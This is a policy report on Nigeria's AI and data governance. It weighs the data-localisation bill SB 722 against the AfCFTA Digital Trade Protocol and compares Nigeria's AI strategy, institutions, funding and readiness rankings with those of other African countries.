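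A clothing shop in Accra might sell online to customers in Lagos and keep its records on a server in Ghana. This example assumes that both countries have ratified the protocol and that it is in force. Under SB 722, the shop would need a server in Nigeria and NITDA's approval to send customers' data to Ghana.

Both requirements conflict with the African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade*. Article 22 bars a state from requiring companies from other member countries to use or locate servers on its territory in order to do business there. Article 20 requires states to let those companies move data across borders. The annex on data transfers, in the AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Annexes* (2025), treats any "prohibition, condition, restriction, or limitation" as a restriction, which would include NITDA's approvals.

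Nigeria could appeal to the exceptions for security and other legitimate public policy aims. But a measure under these exceptions must not discriminate arbitrarily, act as a disguised trade barrier or restrict more than necessary. SB 722 would probably fail these tests because it covers dress sizes as well as bank details and is aimed mainly at foreign companies. A Ghanaian shop would face costs that a Nigerian competitor would not.

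The protocol would be much less of an obstacle if the shop were American. It protects only companies of member countries, so Nigeria could impose SB 722 on a company based in California without breaking the protocol. An American company's Kenyan subsidiary might still qualify for protection, because the definition requires substantial operations in a member country but not African ownership.

So the two kinds of sovereignty conflict, but only over data that moves within Africa. The protocol encourages members to build and use data centres in one another's countries, while SB 722 treats a server in Accra as just as foreign as one in California. Exempting companies from other member countries would remove most of the conflict.

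The government's own plans are narrower than the bill. On 17 August 2026 it released a new cloud policy. The law firm Templars' *Nigeria’s National Digital Cloud Policy* (2026) explains that the policy took effect at once, except for the part on sovereignty, which needs the president's approval. NITDA's director general, Abdullahi, described the related National Cloud Infrastructure Strategy at a conference in Nairobi in September. allAfrica's *Nigeria Links Data Sovereignty, Ai to Fresh Digital Infrastructure Investment* (2026) reports that he said the requirements would focus largely on sensitive data such as financial, health and intelligence records. Companies could keep those records in Nigeria and use public cloud services for other work.

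| Data | SB 722 | NITDA's approach | Digital Trade Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Ghanaian shop's orders | Must stay in Nigeria unless NITDA approves a transfer | Probably free to leave | Free to leave |
| A Ghanaian clinic's records on Nigerian patients | Same | Sensitive, so probably kept in Nigeria | Nigeria may restrict transfers, but must allow them if the patient consents |
| Files held for the Nigerian government | Unclear | Kept in Nigeria if sensitive | Not covered |

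NITDA's approach could mostly fit the protocol if it lets patients consent to the transfer of their health records. A complete ban on such transfers would breach the protocol unless Nigeria could justify it under the general exceptions.

Abdullahi's reasons are more of a problem than his list. He told investors that rules requiring certain financial transactions to be processed in Nigeria could create demand for local data centres. That is sensible industrial policy, but Ghana could quote his remark as evidence of a disguised trade barrier. Growing a domestic cloud industry is not among the protocol's examples of legitimate aims, which are security, public order, morals and health.

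Nigeria already has some localisation rules, although Chambers and Partners' *Data Localisation in Nigeria* says, with qualifications, that the country has no data localisation law. Templars' *Path to a Digital Economy* (2026) lists rules from NITDA and other regulators that keep "sovereign data", some subscriber data and bank verification numbers in the country. Nigeria would have five years from the protocol's entry into force to bring such rules into line with it. A new law like SB 722 would be harder to defend, because the protocol also directs members not to take measures inconsistent with it.

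There is no legal conflict yet, because SB 722 is only a bill, the sovereignty part of the cloud policy awaits approval, and the protocol is apparently not in force. Even once it is, the shop in Accra could not use the protocol's dispute procedure, which is for governments. Whether a conflict arises depends largely on the National Assembly. According to UNECA, the UN's economic commission for Africa, the Assembly's two presiding officers have endorsed its role in aligning national law with continental obligations.

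The protocol also limits how far Nigeria can favour domestic AI products. Its annex on emerging technologies requires members to treat AI from other member countries no less favourably than their own. The protocol exempts government purchasing and subsidies, so Nigeria could still buy Nigerian software for its ministries, but it could not give that software a general market advantage over software from Ghana.

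### The critics and the government's case

Critics say Nigeria is deploying AI faster than it is protecting people from it. In allAfrica, Madueke cites GovGuide Nigeria, an assistant that the ministry launched in May 2026 with NCAIR, Meta and the company Publica AI. It helps people use government services in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. The design meetings for the Trust did not begin until a month later.

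Her stronger evidence concerns an existing right. The Data Protection Act lets people refuse decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions, and gives them a right to human intervention where an exception applies. But the Nigeria Data Protection Commission wrote in its annual report for 2024 that many organisations ignore the requirement, which it called "quite notorious in credit scoring". It also suspected that many people had been refused benefits without learning the real reason. A new AI law would not help them much if companies could ignore it as easily.

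Madueke also wants public agencies to be able to inspect the systems they buy. Otherwise an agency could not find out why a supplier's model had made a mistake, and a human reviewer would have little information to assess.

Another complaint is that public bodies keep their data in silos. The Open Data Initiative was meant to remedy this, but NCAIR's two-year account has no heading for it. The closest entries are local or private projects, such as a data access scheme in Edo State and an open-data tool from the civic group BudgIT. This suggests that the national scheme has made little progress, since an official list of achievements would probably mention any.

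The government replies that foundations come first. In London, Tijani said its job was to provide infrastructure and governance so that businesses could innovate. He is trying to raise $2 billion for 90,000 km of fibre-optic cable. In November 2026, he told the Oxford Global Think Tank that private investment was essential to turn the reforms into jobs (Jeremiah, 2026, *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive*).

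This is a good answer to complaints about slow results, because few Nigerian companies can use AI without reliable power and internet access, and two years is a short time to build either. It is a weaker answer on protection, because the government already uses AI in its own services.

But regulators have done more on protection than the critics acknowledge. Since September 2025, a directive under the Data Protection Act has required organisations to assess the impact of high-risk automated decisions and to test AI tools in low-risk settings before using them. From March 2028, the central bank will require financial institutions to have the AI models they use against money laundering independently checked every year, including for bias. Regulators made both rules without an AI law. Enforcement is harder, as the Commission's own report shows.

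### The AU's progress on its own plan

There is less evidence on the AU's side. The first phase of its plan covers national strategies, and seven of the nine countries in Buza and Taha's comparison had adopted a strategy or policy by July 2026. Some did so before the AU's plan, so the plan cannot explain all seven.

The AU itself has mostly produced texts that call for more work. In March 2025 its human rights commission told a special rapporteur to develop guidelines on monitoring technology companies. In April 2026 the Peace and Security Council suggested an African centre of excellence on AI in a communiqué. In June 2026 communications ministers endorsed the African Digital Compact again, two years after its adoption.

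Buza and Taha mention none of the tools that the Continental Strategy promised for tracking progress, such as the readiness index and the online dashboard. They also don't mention the regional ethics board or the yearly conference on AI safety. Some of these may still exist, since their survey is about Nigeria. But an index or dashboard in regular use would rate Nigeria too, and would have been useful to them.

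The AfCFTA Secretariat, the AU's trade body, has done more. It has published detailed annexes to the protocol, and its programme with Google is training 7,500 small businesses in 19 countries. One of the programme's three modules is a course on AI. This work supports the Continental Strategy's aims, but it comes from a trade agreement that has its own secretariat and will have binding rules once enough states ratify the protocol.

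## How Nigeria compares with other African countries

Nigeria is among the leading African countries on AI policy, but not the leader. Researchers who compare it with its peers rate its policy documents highly but its public funding poorly. They disagree about how much the government has done with AI in practice, mainly because they measure different things.

### Strategies, bills and institutions

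Buza and Taha compare Nigeria with Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa. They use Digital Policy Alert's database, whose staff have logged each policy step since 2020, checked it against official documents and classified all nine countries in the same way. The comparison is a good guide to which strategies, bills and institutions exist, but it does not measure how well they work, and it does not rank the countries.

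Algeria and South Africa are the two countries without an adopted strategy. Buza and Taha classify Algeria's strategy as a draft. South Africa's government withdrew its National AI Policy because the policy cited sources that do not exist, and Buza and Taha list no replacement as of July 2026.

The number of African countries that have adopted an AI strategy depends on what "adopted" means. A table in the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* (2026) says Ghana adopted its strategy in 2023 and Algeria in 2024. But Ghana's president launched the current strategy only on 24 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President of Ghana launched National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2035* (2026). Buza and Taha count Morocco's AI roadmap, while the OECD leaves Morocco out.

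These nine countries are not typical of Africa. The OECD's table lists about 17 African countries with a strategy by April 2026, less than a third of the AU's 55 members. So Nigeria is ahead of most of the continent in having a strategy, but level with most of its main rivals.

None of the nine has a comprehensive AI law. Kenya's AI Bill, which reached the Senate in February 2026, would require companies to assess the risks of their systems and the effects on human rights, keep records and allow for human oversight. Morocco's bill would ban AI systems with unacceptable risks and require authorisation for AI in critical infrastructure. Kenya's bill is the closest known match to the rights-based approach that the AU recommends, though Nigeria's unpublished bills might also match that approach.

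Egypt's AI institutions are further along than Nigeria's. Its National Council for AI works under the cabinet, and its duties include overseeing the national strategy. Nigeria's NCAIR is a centre inside an agency of one ministry, and the National AI Trust is still being set up. Ghana's Responsible AI Authority also does not yet operate as an independent body, and Kenya's AI commissioner has only been proposed in the bill.

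Buza and Taha call Nigeria's approach "strategy-led" and "incremental", a description that would fit most of the other eight.

### Scores for policy and delivery

Onunwa and Shehu (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, went further and gave each country a mark. They wrote the report for Column, a British media and research firm. Their twelve criteria fall into four groups:

- policy design: a finished strategy, how specific it is, and which institution is in charge;
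- implementation: budgets, public participation and projects under way;
- accountability: law, ethics and monitoring;
- outside links: regional work, international work and foreign investment in AI.

Nigeria scored 18 out of a possible 24 points, tying with Senegal and Zambia for sixth place among the 24 countries assessed. Egypt and Ethiopia scored 20, and Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa scored 19. Ghana scored 17 and Rwanda 16.

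Onunwa and Shehu praise Nigeria for consulting widely and for "tangible" progress on implementation, such as the N-ATLAS language model and the AI Scaling Hub. They call funding its weakest area. The strategy had no budget lines, and early work relied on $3.5 million from two UN agencies and three American technology companies. They also found no binding law and no formal system for monitoring progress.

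The marks are best read as informed opinion. Onunwa and Shehu do not publish the points for each criterion, so readers cannot see where Nigeria lost its six points. They give Tanzania 10 points in one paragraph and 13 in another. They also judged Nigeria on its 2024 draft, although the ministry had published the final text a month earlier. One more point for a finished strategy would have tied Nigeria with Kenya.

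However, some of the praise for implementation was premature, since the government did not inaugurate the AI Scaling Hub until eight months after the report came out.

Nigerian journalists repeated the findings of Column's report, so their articles do not independently confirm them. Ozibo (2025), in *Funding gap threatens Nigeria's AI growth despite strong implementation*, reported that Nigeria led West Africa in AI adoption and investment but had a major funding shortfall. Aimuengheuwa (2025), in *Nigeria's AI Vision Stumbles on Funding, Law Gaps*, put the country in Africa's second tier.

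### The readiness index

Nigerian media most often quote the ranking from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Its *Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) ranked Nigeria 70th of 195 countries and fifth in Africa. The better-known figure of 72nd, which appears in Channels TV's *Nigeria's AI Journey Gains Momentum, Hits Global Top 35 for Policy* (2026), comes from a December 2025 version. Oxford Insights replaced that version in January because it contained wrong scores.

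The correction also moved other African countries from their places in the December list, which Telegraph.ng's *Nigeria ranks 72nd globally in 2025 government AI readiness index* reproduced. Kenya fell from 65th to 68th, South Africa rose from 67th to 65th, and Ghana rose from 85th to 78th. If correcting errors can move Ghana seven places, the five-place gap between South Africa and Nigeria means very little.

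Nigeria reportedly ranked 103rd in the 2023 edition (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023). It may well have improved since then, but its rise of 33 places in two years does not show by how much, because the index changed. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The new one measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", which also covers AI in the wider economy and protection from its harms. The 2024 index had 40 indicators in three groups, as UCLA's *Data Critique* explains, and the 2025 index has 69 in six. Egypt also rose, from 65th to 51st in the December version, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*.

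The scores within a single edition are more useful. The table shows four of the six, each out of 100, next to the marks from Onunwa and Shehu.

| Country | Onunwa and Shehu (of 24) | Oxford Insights rank | Policy capacity | Governance | AI infrastructure | Public sector adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 20 | 52 | 100 | 68 | 48 | 60 |
| South Africa | 19 | 65 | 43 | 77 | 60 | 65 |
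| Kenya | 19 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 39 | 62 |
| Nigeria | 18 | 70 | 81 | 78 | 39 | 47 |
| Rwanda | 16 | 74 | 73 | 79 | 34 | 54 |
| Ghana | 17 | 78 | 54 | 66 | 46 | 53 |
| Ethiopia | 20 | 91 | 50 | 55 | 28 | 45 |

Nigeria does best on policy capacity, where it ranks 35th in the world. Iida and colleagues attribute this to investment in the country's AI sector, detailed policy documents and "a stated intention" to cooperate more with other countries. A government can produce the last two without carrying out its policies.

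They also credit Nigeria with a detailed roadmap of short-term and long-term goals. If they mean the 2025 text, the ministry may have filled in more of the draft's empty implementation plan than other descriptions of the text suggest.

Nigeria does much worse on public sector adoption, with only Ethiopia below it in the table. This seems to contradict Onunwa and Shehu, who count implementation among Nigeria's strengths. Both could be right, because a country can have a good language model and several promising pilots while most of its offices still run on paper. Onunwa and Shehu give credit for visible projects, including those partly funded by donors, while Oxford Insights looks at whether the government tests AI, expands what works and can deliver services online.

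Ethiopia shares first place in Onunwa and Shehu's comparison but comes 91st in the Oxford Insights one, mostly because the first rewards its AI institute and dedicated budget, while the second also measures its weak infrastructure. Because ranks depend so much on the criteria, no single one can settle where Nigeria stands, but both comparisons put Egypt ahead of it and Kenya and South Africa close to it. CIPIT's *The State of AI in Africa Report* (2025), from a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, similarly groups Nigeria with Kenya, South Africa and Ghana as countries that have made "notable strides".

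### Is Nigeria a model on ethics?

Shuaib Agaka, a technology journalist in Kano, argues in allAfrica's *Nigeria's Strategies in AI Development Across Africa* (2024) that Nigeria could become a model for the continent. He reasons that Kenya, South Africa and Egypt concentrate on innovation and growth, while Nigeria gives equal weight to ethics. He points to NITDA's plans for rules on transparency, privacy and cybersecurity, and to existing data protection rules with penalties. He also thinks NITDA gives Nigeria central leadership that other countries lack.

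Nigeria's governance score is higher than Kenya's and Egypt's, and slightly higher than South Africa's. Its data protection rules also cover some of what its strategy leaves out. For example, the 2024 draft had no measure on children, but the law requires a parent's or guardian's consent before anyone processes a child's data, as Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria's Progress* notes. The global report that article describes credits Nigeria for this, but warns that responsible AI takes more than data protection and digital skills.

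Agaka overstates the contrast between Nigeria and other countries. Kenya made ethics, equity and inclusion one of the six areas of its strategy, according to Bizcommunity's *Kenya launches national strategy for responsible AI development*. Onunwa and Shehu describe Egypt's ethical commitments as strong and tie them to the OECD's principles. They also count 35 African countries with data protection laws, so having one does not set Nigeria apart. Egypt and Ethiopia both have central leadership.

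Nigeria has also been slow to turn its ethical commitments into rules. Iida and colleagues found that 14 countries in sub-Saharan Africa were developing AI ethics principles, but only Namibia had published guidelines. Namibia had no national AI strategy at the time. Kenya was the region's only member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study and test advanced AI.

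Ghana had a good opportunity to use Nigeria as a model, but its Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations based the AI authority planned in the *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) on bodies in Singapore, Egypt and the United Kingdom. Nigeria's agreement with Sierra Leone on adapting AI models to local languages is a better sign of Nigerian influence, though it covers technology rather than ethics.

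### Are others ahead on law, money or computing power?

No African country is far ahead on AI law. Mauritius has had binding rules on automated financial advice since 2021, but they cover only investment services. Kenya has the most detailed bill, though the country started from a similar position to Nigeria's. The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) calls Kenya the leader in developing AI solutions in sub-Saharan Africa but criticises its lack of responsive regulation.

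Nigeria compares least favorably with other African countries on funding, because it has published no equivalent to their figures. Ethiopia allocated 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million) to its AI institute in its 2025 federal budget, 42% more than the year before. South Africa set aside 98.5 million rand for 2025/26, part of a 484 million rand (about $27 million) plan for AI and other digital research. Senegal estimated that its strategy would cost about $46 million, which at least gives parliament and donors a figure to work with.

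The largest figures are less reliable. Onunwa and Shehu write that Kenya "committed" 152 billion shillings, or about $1.1 billion, to its strategy, but The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* describes this as the plan's cost and adds that the government has yet to fully work out how to pay for it.

Ghana plans a National AI Fund of 5 billion cedis for 2025 to 2030 and 15 billion for the following five years. Its AI strategy promises to create the fund and suggests contributions from mining and oil, so in December 2025 the money was still only planned. The MyJoyOnline commentary *How September's Pan-African AI Summit amplifies Ghana's AI ambitions* (2026) nevertheless praises the strategy because "It is funded."

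South Africa has a clear lead over Nigeria in computing power, with an infrastructure score of 60 to Nigeria's 39. Kenya's score is almost the same as Nigeria's, despite a $1 billion pledge from Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 that includes a data centre running on geothermal power.

Ghana has set numerical targets for computing power, which Nigeria's 2024 draft did not, but the targets are too unrealistic to give Ghana much of an advantage. Ghana's ministry wants the country's computers to perform 10²¹ operations per second by 2027 and 10²⁵ by 2035. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵, so the first target would require about a million of them and the second about ten billion. The drafters may have confused speed with the total number of operations needed to train a large AI model, for which 10²⁵ would be reasonable.

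### Who refers to the Continental Strategy?

Kenya published its AI strategy in March 2025, eight months after the AU adopted the Continental Strategy and six months before Nigeria's final text. Iida and colleagues quote a passage in which Kenya's government calls the AU's strategy a "robust framework for ensuring AI's responsible and ethical use". Inside Privacy's *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025–2030* also notes that the Kenyan strategy explicitly refers to the AU's plans. Kenya's drafters therefore referred to the Continental Strategy even though they had less time to read it than Nigeria's drafters did.

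Ghana's approach is more like Nigeria's. The foreword and executive summary of its strategy, dated December 2025, don't mention the Continental Strategy. The strategy claims full alignment with UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. It also notes that its eight pillars overlap with those in an AI blueprint from the Smart Africa alliance, so Ghana does draw on an African framework other than the AU's. Nigeria's apparent choice not to mention the Continental Strategy is therefore not unusual.

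A country's reference to the AU is weak evidence that it follows the AU's strategy. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) aims to make Kenya "Africa's leading artificial intelligence (AI) hub" and to protect the country's data sovereignty. Nigeria similarly hopes to lead Africa and depend less on foreign technology, and Ghana also wants to be the leading African hub.

Ghana also goes further than Nigeria in favouring domestic products. It would require every government agency to use GhanaChat, a planned state language model, and other AI made in Ghana. Nigeria only states a preference, so a Nigerian company could find it harder to sell AI to ministries in Accra than a Ghanaian company would in Abuja. The AfCFTA protocol would not help the Nigerian company because it exempts government purchasing. But Ghana's wording on talent is closer to the AU's than Nigeria's is,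 because Ghana wants to bring home skilled "African" AI professionals, not only Ghanaians.

According to Onunwa and Shehu, Egypt chaired the AU's working group on AI, whose members helped with the Continental Strategy. This gave Egypt a direct way to influence the AU's plans. Nigeria has no comparable role on record.
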